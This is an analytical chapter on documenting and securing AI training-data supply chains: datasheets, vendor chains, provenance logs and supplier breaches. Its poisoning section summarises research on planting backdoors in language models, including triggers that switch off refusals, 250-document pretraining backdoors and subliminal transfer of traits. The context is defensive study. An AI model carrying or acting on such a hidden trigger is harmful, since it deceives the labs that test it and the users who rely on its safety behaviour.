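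Motive matters when judging what a company has already done, but less when deciding who should fix the chain. Thompson argues that people who know an organisation's structure is causing harm, and can change it, are responsible if they don't. He would put named overseers in charge of finding and correcting such faults, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the faults remain. In a lab, that could mean one person who sees every data contract and can stop a purchase.

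Thompson admits that the overseer's job is hard to fill. The overseer has to know the organisation well and be independent of it, but people often learn the most from colleagues they are close to. A buyer who has worked with a vendor for five years may be the first to notice a problem but also the most reluctant to report it. In a lab where individual researchers make their own deals with vendors, there may be no overseer.

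## Datasheets and other dataset documentation

An overseer can question a purchase of data only if someone has recorded what the lab bought and where it came from. The finished model can't replace that record because, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*, nothing in a language model's parameters links back to its training data by default. Researchers have therefore designed several formats for describing a dataset while people still remember how they made it. The best known is the datasheet, in which a dataset's creators answer set questions about how and why they made it.

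*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. An engineer can use the datasheet to check whether a capacitor suits a circuit before soldering it in. Gebru and colleagues argued that people who train models need the same kind of information about datasets, because a flaw in a dataset can spread through a whole system. They circulated a draft in March 2018, and the journal version appeared in 2021.

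An engineer who doubts a capacitor's datasheet can measure the capacitor using methods set out in international standards. The reader of a dataset's datasheet has to trust its writer far more, because measuring an audio file, for example, won't show whether the people in it agreed to be recorded.

### What the questions cover

The questions in a datasheet fall into seven sections: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators should read all the questions before they collect anything, then answer each section's questions when they reach that stage. Creators who know they will have to describe how they obtained consent may plan the project differently.

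An early version of "Datasheets for Datasets" had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies and found that teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped together, so the researchers moved these questions into the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones.

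Gebru and colleagues request the exact words that people agreed to, which probably makes datasheets more useful for accountability. A vendor can believe that it has complied with the law and be wrong, but if it has to reproduce the wording, readers can judge for themselves. Anyone who read iRobot's consent forms would have seen that they never mentioned human labellers.

Creators of data about people also have to state whether they collected it directly or through third parties, whether they notified those people, and whether anyone who consented could later withdraw.

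### A datasheet for the Beijing order

Nobody has published a datasheet for the order for 100,000 questions and answers that Z Finance describes. The table shows how the lab might have answered a datasheet's questions using only its contract, the delivery and its spot check.

| Question from *Datasheets for Datasets* | The lab's likely answer | How good the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| "For what purpose was the dataset created?" | To train a model in law, medicine and programming | First-hand and true |
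| "Who created this dataset … and on behalf of which entity" | The tier-one vendor, on behalf of the lab | Half true, since the vendor passed the work on |
| "Who was involved in the data collection process" | People with suitable knowledge, according to the vendor | Second-hand and probably false |
| "how were they compensated" | Blank, or 50 yuan an item | False if it gives the lab's price, which is 17 to 33 times what the students earned |
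| "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" | Reviewers found none in their sample | True of the sample, false of the order |
| "Did the individuals in question consent to the collection and use of their data?" | Left out | Blank |

The lab could leave out the last question without breaking any rule. Gebru and colleagues tell creators to omit questions that do not apply, and to skip those about notice and consent if the dataset does not relate to people. A dataset of medical and legal questions may not seem to relate to people. But if a student copied a patient's question from a health forum, the dataset contains a real person's symptoms without the lab knowing. A reader who finds no answer on the datasheet cannot tell whether the question did not apply or nobody knew the answer. A buyer could solve this by rejecting blank answers but accepting "unknown".

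The companies further down the vendor chain could correct most of the lab's answers. The tier-one vendor knows the subcontractor's name and how much of the lab's payment it kept for itself, though it may not want the lab to see that figure. The provincial subcontractor knows which campus agents took which batches and what it paid them.

An agent can identify the students, at least by their accounts in a chat group, and knows what they earned. A student knows whether she understood the legal question, looked up the answer or pasted it from a chatbot. She may not know which lab wanted the data, in which case she could not fill in the motivation section, the easiest one for the lab to complete. Whoever ran the scripts knows that they were used, which is the most important fact about the dataset, but also has the strongest reason to hide it.

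A complete datasheet would therefore need answers from every tier, and a company would lose its margin or its client by giving several of those answers. The order also needs two descriptions, one for the 5,000 polished items and another for the 95,000 that came from scripts. If a vendor fills in one form for the whole delivery, it can describe how it made the polished items and let readers assume the rest are similar.

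### Data statements and Data Cards

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a form for documenting language data. It has separate entries for the speakers whose language is in the dataset and the annotators who labelled it, with details such as age, native language and socioeconomic status. For the Swahili recordings, the speaker entry would cover the worker, her mother and the neighbour, and the annotator entry would cover the people who transcribed the recordings. A lab that wanted Canadians to judge politeness could check the annotator entry to see whether the annotators were Canadian.

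Facts about speakers and annotators have to come from those people themselves, usually through whoever recruited them. When a worker in Kenya uses a Canadian's account, the vendor will, in good faith, describe the Canadian instead of the worker. Publishing detailed facts also reduces privacy. A lab that hires five Breton speakers and publishes their ages and occupations may have identified them to people in their village.

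Bender and Friedman also say that when a dataset is built from older ones, its creators should attach the older datasets' data statements. This could preserve the original record through several sales if the sellers are honest. It would not work for "black data", whose sellers either lack the record or are pretending that the recordings are new.

Google's Data Cards mainly make documentation easier to read. Gebru and colleagues mention an early example, a lightweight datasheet that Google released with its Open Images dataset. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) develops the format further and arranges the questions by depth. "Telescopes" give an overview that suits any dataset, "periscopes" add technical detail, and "microscopes" cover human decisions that a reader could not work out from the data, and the reasons for them. A lab's lawyer can stop after the overview,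 while an engineer can read on to learn, for example, why reviewers checked only 5% of a delivery.

The team that produced a dataset supplies the facts in its Data Card. The format helps colleagues combine what they each know, which would be useful in a lab where individual researchers buy their own data. It adds no information about the students, because none of those colleagues has met them.

### Machine-readable descriptions

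A lab that receives hundreds of deliveries cannot study a long document for each one. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset in a structured file that software can read. It builds on schema.org, the vocabulary that many websites use to describe their contents to search engines. The file gives the dataset's creator and licence, lists the data files and explains how to load them. An extension adds fields for how people collected and annotated the data and who the annotators were.

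With such files, a lab's software could automatically reject any delivery without a licence or a description of the annotators. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) want AI documentation in general to move this way. They note that the "system cards" companies publish about their AI products still rely heavily on human-written text, and that technical standards for recording data provenance remain unfinished.

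Gebru and colleagues did not want dataset creators to automate datasheets, because they hoped that writing the answers would make them think about what they were doing. A program can still check that no answer is missing, as long as a person writes the answers. Thinking through the questions is most useful to someone designing a new collection project, while the automatic check is most useful to a buyer comparing many vendors.

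Software can find a missing answer much more easily than a false one. It would accept "licensed physicians" in a field for annotators even if someone else wrote the medical answers. Croissant files can also include a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that will no longer match if anyone changes the file. A checksum would reveal tampering after the vendor calculated it, but not the 95,000 padded items in the Beijing order, which were there from the start.

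### Documentation by data workers

*Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli et al., 2022) proposes recording how people produce data, as well as describing the finished dataset, and designing the record with the workers. The researchers spent two and a half years working with data workers at two companies, in Bulgaria and Argentina, that collect and annotate data for outside clients. The project included 33 interviews, five design workshops and several prototypes. They concluded that because the same record has to serve groups with different needs, it should have a stable core but be flexible enough for each group to use in its own way.

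Such a record could include the instructions, later changes to them and workers' questions. For the Brazilians who checked posts for Meta, it could have shown the poor guidelines and tight time limit, from which an alert buyer might have guessed that some workers would turn to ChatGPT.

This approach comes closest to asking the people who know, but it also demands the most from them. If describing an answer takes a student as long as writing it, her hourly earnings fall by half unless someone pays for the description. A worker who admits to using a chatbot may lose her job, and Sama's search for whoever had spoken to the Swedish newspapers suggests how a vendor might respond to unwelcome information. Workers would need pay for the time and some protection from the employer who reads their answers first.

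It is also unclear how far the findings extend, because both companies had agreed to cooperate with researchers for years. A campus agent who recruits strangers through a chat group for a week's work has little reason to hold a design workshop.

### What companies document in practice

Dataset documentation often omits even the licence, which sets the terms on which others may use the data. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 public text datasets. The group traced each dataset to its original creators and compared the licence it found with the one shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and more than half of the licences they did show were wrong.

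The creators of these datasets had often published a licence, but the information disappeared when someone else uploaded a copy. This makes the audit good evidence about hand-offs, though its figures describe public datasets as they stood in 2023 and don't measure the error rate in private sales. Outsiders can at least look up the source of a public dataset, but they usually cannot see a purchased one.

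In a later study (2024), the group examined nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences themselves, but over 80% of the material in the widely used ones came from sources that restricted commercial use. A company that checked only the final dataset's licence would miss most of these restrictions.

Documentation of purchased data depends on what labs choose to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they adequately disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

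The fall exaggerates the change, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added new companies. They also had to gather the information themselves for six developers, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted a report. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power it used for training, but it no longer did so in 2025.

Twelve of the indicators concern how a company acquires data. For each method, such as licensing data or paying people to produce it, the company has to name its five main sources. Other indicators cover what it pays for licensed data and the instructions it gives data workers. These disclosures would be a real improvement on the forms that OpenAI and Anthropic published without naming a supplier. But the Beijing lab could presumably satisfy the indicator about sources by naming its five largest vendors, since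 it did not know that the students in the dormitories were a source.

A higher score may also add little information about vendors. Wan and colleagues recall that in 2024 companies disclosed much more about human labour in data creation than before, partly because several clarified that they did not use any. Readers learned nothing from those clarifications about the companies that do buy data from people.

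Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the links between datasets and models from public documents. In *Model Maps*, they drew maps by hand for 15 families of models. Each map shows the websites, datasets, benchmarks and other models that influenced a model, joined by arrows that are each labelled with one of 13 kinds of dependency. Together the maps contain 1,161 items and 2,778 dependencies, and some items are as many as nine steps from the final model.

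The map of OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has 681 items, equal to 59% of that total. OLMo 3 may be unusually complicated, but its developers also publish unusually full records of their work, so a small map may mean only that a company disclosed little.

The dependencies in these maps include data generated by other models. In an example Hong and colleagues found in Anthropic's technical report, an early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements generated by Claude 3 after accidentally being trained on them. If the scripts in the Beijing order used a chatbot, an accurate map would have an arrow from that chatbot to the dataset. But only whoever ran the scripts could draw that arrow, and the maps have no standard place for that person because their items are digital objects, not vendors or workers. Hong and colleagues also stopped tracing once they reached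 a website, an outside AI service or another foundation model.

### Whether an unverified statement is worth having

A sceptic could say that a datasheet is just a company's unchecked description of itself, written by someone at the top of the vendor chain who doesn't know what happened at the bottom. Gebru and colleagues concede much of this, writing that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or as proof of what a dataset contains.

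*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions, since the existing questions already cover some of what a security reviewer needs. These questions may reveal carelessness, but a supplier who has deliberately tampered with data will lie on the form.

Some labs may prefer not to know the answers to a datasheet's questions. Z Finance quotes an unnamed procurement manager who says that outside vendors act as intermediaries for work on the edge of copyright, privacy and the law. A lab that buys data for this reason is paying to keep its distance from that work, and a full datasheet would remove that distance. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose a company to legal risk, so lawyers may make even a well-meaning employee's answers vaguer.

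That legal risk is also the best argument for datasheets. If a vendor states in a datasheet that licensed doctors produced every medical answer, the lab can pick twenty answers and ask for the doctors' registration numbers. If the vendor cannot supply them, the lab has grounds to withhold payment or sue. Without the statement, the vendor could reply that it had never promised doctors. In Bovens's terms, a forum can use the datasheet to question the actor, and the contract can provide the consequences.

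The argument holds only for statements that could turn out to be false. "Qualified contributors followed our guidelines" is vague enough to write about almost any dataset without being proved wrong. The writer must also be able to know whether the statement is true. A tier-one vendor that describes the students' work is passing on unverified, secondhand information, and would do better to attach its subcontractor's own answers, with the name of the person who gave them.

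A datasheet can be useful even when its answers are unwelcome. Some vendors now buy the internal records of failed companies to rebuild their email, chat and business systems as training environments for models. 硅星人 reports that one of these vendors, Humanlaya, looks for companies that had about 100 people at their peak. An honest datasheet for this data would probably state that nobody had asked the former staff whether a model could train on their messages. The lab could then turn the data down or have the vendor contact them. If it bought the data anyway, it could no longer claim that it didn't know they hadn't been asked.

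## Data poisoning by and through suppliers

A supplier could also use a false datasheet to hide data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to make the trained model misbehave. The misbehaviour may appear for any user, for example as wrong answers about a drug. Or the attacker may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual word. A lab whose tests never include the trigger will see the model behave normally.

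### Four questions about an attacker

Security researchers usually start from a threat model, a description of the attack they are worried about. For training data, it should cover who the attacker is, what data they can access, what they know and what effect they want. The table gives plausible answers for four attackers.

| Attacker | Data they can touch | What they know | Effect they might want |
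|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest worker | Her own answers, labels or rankings | The instructions, and perhaps the client | Sabotage as a protest, or a backdoor she can use herself |
| Dishonest vendor | Everything it delivers, and the records that go with it | The client, the order and how the lab checks deliveries | A model that favours whoever is paying the vendor to interfere |
| Outsider who buys or breaks into a vendor | Whatever the purchase or the stolen passwords open up | Possibly the plans of several labs | A backdoor in one lab's model |
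| Someone who edits web pages before collection | Pages that labs or vendors may later copy | Whatever is public about the collection | A change in any model that trains on the web |

A worker can poison only the data she produces, but that may be enough. A student who wrote 250 of the 100,000 items in the Beijing order would have supplied 0.25% of it and earned 375 to 750 yuan.

A vendor can alter far more of the data and has a better idea of what the lab will notice. Some outsourcing firms already use this knowledge to get padded work past spot checks, by polishing the first 5% of a delivery. A subcontractor knows less about the lab but has access to every item it handles, and the lab may not know the subcontractor exists.

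An outsider who breaks into a vendor gains the vendor's access but has no business to lose. If the vendor serves several labs, one break-in may reach all of them. An attacker can also edit web pages without contacting any supplier, and a vendor that copies an edited page will pass it on to the lab in a paid delivery.

The effect an attacker wants also determines how easily the lab will notice the attack. Comparing a model's scores with and without a vendor's data would probably expose an attempt to make the model much worse at law, but not a backdoor that leaves the scores unchanged.

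### Poisoning, careless work, bias and theft

Poisoning differs from careless work in its intent. Whoever ran the scripts in the Beijing order meant to deceive the buyer but presumably didn't care how the finished model behaved.

Poisoning also affects models differently from carelessness. Careless mistakes vary and partly cancel out, while an attacker's items all push the model in the same direction. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that large models tolerate random errors in their training data well, but that a tiny number of deliberate ones can produce a chosen mistake. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites attacks in which poisoning 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make a model's medical answers worse. Even if a lab's models have performed well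 despite plenty of padded data, the lab can't assume that they would withstand poisoning.

Data can be biased without anyone intending it. If a lab asks only Canadians which replies sound polite, its model will learn Canadian manners, even though everyone did honest work. But bias can be hard to tell from poisoning. An annotator who always prefers one party's arguments may sincerely find them better, or someone may be paying her. Her rankings would look the same either way, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as messages or payments.

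A thief who copies training data leaves the original unchanged. The lab loses a secret, but its model behaves the same. Data poisoning can start with the same break-in, so a lab that learns of a theft also has to check whether the thief changed anything.

### Two experiments from 2023

Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could insert bad material into large public datasets then in use. Many of these datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and users downloaded the images themselves. Some of the domain names in those addresses had since expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later users would download.

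"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" (Carlini et al., 2023) examines ten datasets distributed as lists of image URLs, where anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change the images it serves. It estimates that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For two of the largest, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have bought 0.01%, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. The paper also reports that someone could vandalise Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy, so that the vandalism would stay in the copy after moderators had removed it from the site.

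These figures measure an attacker's access to the data more than the harm that could result. Earlier research had found that poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough for some attacks, but it assumed the attacker could change the captions as well as the images. Carlini and colleagues also warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the ten datasets added a check that each downloaded file still matches the original, which partly fixed this weakness. The general problem remains wherever someone approves data at one time and a lab trains on it later, as when a lab approves a vendor's sample in March and receives the rest in June.

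*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker inside the vendor chain, an annotator who ranks a model's answers. A lab that trains on rankings usually first builds a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then trains the main model to earn high scores from it. Rando and Tramèr falsified some of the rankings in a public Anthropic dataset, aiming to make a secret word later switch off the main model's refusals.

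Falsifying 0.5% of the rankings, or 212 comparisons, reduced the reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Without the word, the model did about as well as before, even with 10% of the rankings falsified. The main model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. For models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the attacker generally had to falsify about 5% of the rankings, although less was enough in some conditions.

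In that dataset, 5% is about 2,100 comparisons. It isn't clear whether an attacker facing 100,000 comparisons would need to poison 5,000 of them, which is the same percentage, or still only about 2,100. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that one annotator both writes the request and ranks the answers. They note that a lab could give those jobs to different people, which would make the attack harder for anyone working alone.

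### The study of 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, as researchers had often assumed. Under that assumption, large models seemed harder to poison, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could supply.

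The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on more text, as they normally do. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

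Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, where labs rely more on purchased data. They tried to make an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and found that the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share. The poisoned model's scores on standard tests hardly changed. Results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A lab therefore can't count on good data from its other vendors to dilute poisoned data from one.

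The result has important limits. Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to an attacker, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later stages of a realistic training process. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Models of 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker had access to the data. They note that infiltrating a lab's contractors is possible, but that its feasibility is "less well studied".

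### Finding 250 items among 100,000

Suppose 250 of the 100,000 items in an order like the Beijing one were poisoned, and the lab read a random 5%. Its sample of 5,000 would contain about 12 poisoned items, far fewer than the number of bad items in a sample from a padded order. Detection would therefore depend much more on how well the reviewer can recognise one.

If she recognises one in a hundred of the bad items she sees, and each has a 5% chance of being in the sample, she has a 0.05% chance of catching any given one. The chance that all 250 escape is 0.9995 to the power of 250, or about 88%, so the lab has about a 12% chance of catching at least one.

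| Share of bad items a reader recognises | Chance of catching at least one in a 5% sample | Chance if someone reads everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 71% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

The recognition rates are only illustrations. The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from pretraining, where the documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were meant to make the model produce gibberish, so an attacker using short legal answers could need more or fewer.

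Software can read every item cheaply, as in the last column, but it also raises false alarms. If a program flagged 1% of the bad items and one in a thousand of the good ones, it would flag two or three bad items and about 100 good ones, and someone would have to sort them. The table also assumes that the reader has a separate chance of noticing each item. If all 250 are alike and the program can't detect that kind of text, it will miss every one.

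A reviewer who comes across one poisoned answer may mistake it for a typing error, delete it and approve the rest. To catch any others by the same writer, she has to look up who wrote it and read that person's other work.

### Data that looks harmless

Even a reviewer who checks every item in a dataset may find no sign of a trait that the data will pass on to a model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. For instance, a "teacher" model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists comes to like owls as well.

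According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the effect depends on the teacher and the student having started as the same model. This condition rules out many suppliers. A vendor that resells one company's reasoning traces to a lab with a different model can't pass on hidden traits this way, although the lab's model may still pick up habits visible in the text. An attacker could meet the condition more easily if the lab builds on a model that anyone can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen. Workers could also meet it by accident, by pasting in answers from the lab's own chatbot.

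Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make a poisoning attack more effective. They told a small version of Qwen to answer only in German, then had it write number lists for a user named Michael. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users and trained a new student on the mix, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

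They suggest that the ordinary lists give the model something to compare with. When every example mentions Michael, nothing in the data shows that his name matters. With other users' lists in the data, the model can learn that the German-speaking teacher's lists go with his name.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poison was 600 examples in which the answers to Michael used outdated bird names from a 19th-century book. These examples had little effect by themselves. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with bird names still in use, Qwen adopted a 19th-century persona in 71.9% of its answers to Michael. In a test closer to a safety problem, adding clean data raised the share of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when the model received the special instruction that had accompanied the bad examples.

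These models were small, and the attack needed a minimum amount of poisoned data. Poisoned data made up almost 5% of the training data in the German experiment. Clean data wasn't always necessary, since one of Google's Gemma models learned the German habit in one run from 100,000 poisoned lists alone.

The finding still casts doubt on judging a batch by trying it on a very small model, a practice Z Finance describes. A lab that tested the 5,000 lists this way would have seen nothing wrong, and might have created the backdoor itself by combining them with another vendor's honest work. Testing the full mixture is better, but it reveals a backdoor only if someone happens to try the trigger. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) likewise showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

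### The Mercor breach

The experiments start with an attacker who already has access. An outsider might get that access the way criminals reached Mercor in March 2026, through a piece of free software.

LiteLLM is an open-source library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), someone published two malicious versions on March 24, and they stayed online for about 40 minutes. They were designed to search a computer for passwords and access keys and send them to the attackers. The LiteLLM team believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its software.

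A list of every company handling a lab's data would have left out both LiteLLM and Trivy, because neither collects or labels data. Data vendors also depend on a separate chain of software suppliers, whose code runs on the vendors' computers. These suppliers may be just as far beyond the lab's accountability horizon.

Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the company said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and was investigating with outside experts. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats, called Mercor the first victim of this hacking campaign to come forward officially.

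The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims, and it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data.

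The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. It presents the total as Mercor's own finding but attributes the details to court filings and the hackers, so the figures are best treated as the attackers' claim. One contractor's lawsuit filed on April 1 alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud.

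Mercor's customers reacted to the breach in different ways. A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor and was investigating, while Anthropic declined to comment, according to an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that OpenAI kept its projects running while it checked whether the breach had exposed its training data. By July Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), which still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers.

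All these accounts describe theft, and none shows that anyone altered training data. The intruders could have done so only if the stolen keys permitted changes, since some keys permit only reading. A lab could check for alterations by comparing its files with copies from before March 24, but anything workers wrote after the break-in has no earlier copy.

The theft could also help someone plan a later attack. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed information about customers' secret projects. If those reports are right, an attacker may now know which code name belongs to which lab, and perhaps what reviewers look for.

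LiteLLM strengthened its defences after the March attack, but on October 21 its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version, according to its incident reports (LiteLLM, 2026). Checking the signature would not have exposed the problem, because the file did come from LiteLLM.

### Whether suppliers have a motive

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. The later investigations of data vendors found padding, resale and theft, but did not document a supplier poisoning a model that the public then used.

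This is fairly good evidence that clumsy poisoning is uncommon, because a widely used model that behaved strangely would attract attention. It is weaker evidence that careful attacks are uncommon, because a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and a lab that found one might prefer not to announce it.

A sceptic could add that vendors have no reason to poison data. Mercor earns most of its revenue from developers of foundation models and could lose it if a customer caught it tampering. Scale AI lost Google as a customer, reportedly over a fear of leaks. Padding an order saves a vendor money immediately, whereas poisoning it takes effort and earns nothing unless somebody else pays. People who want a chatbot to misbehave also have easier methods. Rando and Tramèr note that researchers keep finding prompts that get past a model's safety training.

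This argument is convincing for the owners of a large vendor, but weaker for people with less to lose. A student paid 3 yuan an item risks very little, and a subcontractor that the lab has never heard of can find other clients. An intruder has no contract to lose, and a government could pay or pressure a supplier whose own interests are purely commercial. Mercor claims to have five million experts. If one in a million of them wanted to harm a model, that would be five people, though each would still need to get suitable work and produce enough bad data to matter.

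A lab with a limited budget should probably spend more of it guarding against padding and theft, which have already happened, than against poisoning. But poisoning could do more damage. A padded order wastes the lab's money and may leave one model weaker at law, while a backdoor that survived training would be in every copy of the model, and anyone who learned the trigger could use it.

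## Records that would let a lab trace its data

A lab that finds a poisoned answer in its training data needs to identify everything else the same person wrote and every model trained on that person's work. It needs much the same information when someone asks where a recording of their voice went, so one set of records can serve both purposes.

### Matching controls to questions

Each control below answers a question that the cases in earlier sections left open.

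| Question | Control | What the lab can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Who made this item? | A pseudonym for each producer, backed by an identity check | Find the person's other work without learning her name |
| Which companies handled it? | A register of subcontractors and a signature at each hand-off | See where a company is missing |
| Who appears in it, and what did they agree to? | A reference to a consent form or licence | Read the wording and have someone contact the signers |
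| What may the lab use it for? | A list of permitted uses that stays with the data | Reject a batch before training on it |
| Has anyone changed it? | A hash and an append-only log | Detect changes that nobody declared |
| Is the content any good? | Random checks that the vendor cannot predict | Find padding and careless work |
| Which models used it? | A link from each batch to each training run | Decide which models to retrain or withdraw |

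Only the random checks examine the content.

### A minimal record for each batch

A batch here is a group of items with the same producer, tools and terms. If a worker starts using a translation program halfway through a job, her later items form a new batch. The table shows a record with invented details for one evening of the Swahili conversations.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SW-0412 |
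| Producer's pseudonym and qualification | P-7Q3, native speaker of Swahili, passed the vendor's listening test |
| Tool or model used | Phone recorder, no AI model |
| Place and date | Dar es Salaam, 14 March 2026 |
| Consent or licence reference | Form version 3, signed by the producer, her mother and a neighbour |
| Permitted uses | Training speech recognition; no voice cloning or resale |
| Each holder | Recruiter, subcontractor, tier-one vendor, lab, with the dates of each hand-off |
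| Each change | Vendor removed four minutes of silence and a spoken phone number |

The record refers to the consent forms but doesn't contain them, so the lab can confirm that three people signed without receiving their names. A consent reference could also borrow fields from the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Data Agreements*, a machine-readable format for data-use terms. These fields include the legal basis for using the data, the region where a company may handle it, and how long the company may keep it after consent ends.

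As in a datasheet, entries should be facts that the writer can know. When IBM tested a set of provenance standards, it objected to a field for whether data was anonymised, because a correct answer depends on several legal definitions. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) explains that the company proposed naming the privacy tool instead. A vendor's technician can truthfully write that she ran a voice-changing program, even if she doesn't know whether a court would call the result anonymous.

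*PROV-DM*, a general provenance model from the web standards body W3C, starts its definition of provenance with the people, institutions and activities that produced the data. Companies can easily leave people out of such records because they tend to think first of files and licences when describing a dataset.

### Binding the record to the data

A record is of little use if someone can alter the data or attach the record to a different file. Preventing this takes four steps.

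The vendor starts by calculating a cryptographic hash, a checksum designed to resist forgery. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 64 characters long whatever the file's size, and changing even one comma produces a different hash. The vendor should hash each recording together with its record. If it hashed only the recording, someone could change the record to cite a broader consent, and the hash would stay the same.

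For a large order, a computer builds a hash tree. It hashes every item to produce a short code, then hashes the codes in pairs, and repeats this until one code represents the whole delivery. With 100,000 items, the vendor can prove that a particular item belongs to the delivery by supplying 17 other codes, without showing the remaining items. The 100,000 item codes take up only about 3.2 megabytes.

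Next, a digital signature connects the code to a person or company. The recruiter adds the date and the name of the subcontractor receiving the file, then signs the code and these details with a private key that only she should have. Anyone can check her signature with the matching public key. The subcontractor signs when it receives the file and again when it passes the file on. If the recruiter named a subcontractor that never signed, the lab can see the gap.

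Editing data changes its hash, so someone has to account for the edit. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends that whoever revises data sign the revision. It also recommends storing a lasting change as a new entry and using signature methods that should withstand quantum computers. Durable signatures matter because a dispute about consent may begin years after the recording.

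The signed entries then go into an append-only log, a list that people can extend but not quietly alter. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing an entry would break every later link. A lab that held the only copy could still hide a change by recalculating the hashes, so the vendor and an outside organisation can each save the log's latest hash every day and compare it with the lab's.

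A permanent log conflicts with a promise to delete data, and the NSA guidance acknowledges that older material may have to be deleted. The log should therefore contain codes and pseudonyms but no names, recordings or consent forms. The lab could then delete the recording of the neighbour's voice and keep only the evidence that the file once existed.

Finally, the lab lists the batches that went into each training run. Whenever it merges, filters or rewrites data, it has to record the result as a new batch and link it to the batches it came from. Some data also affects a model indirectly, through another model. If workers' rankings train a reward model that is then used to train a chatbot, a list of the chatbot's own training files would omit the rankings. Hong and colleagues treat tuning one model on another's ratings as a separate kind of dependency, which would keep the rankings linked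 to the chatbot.

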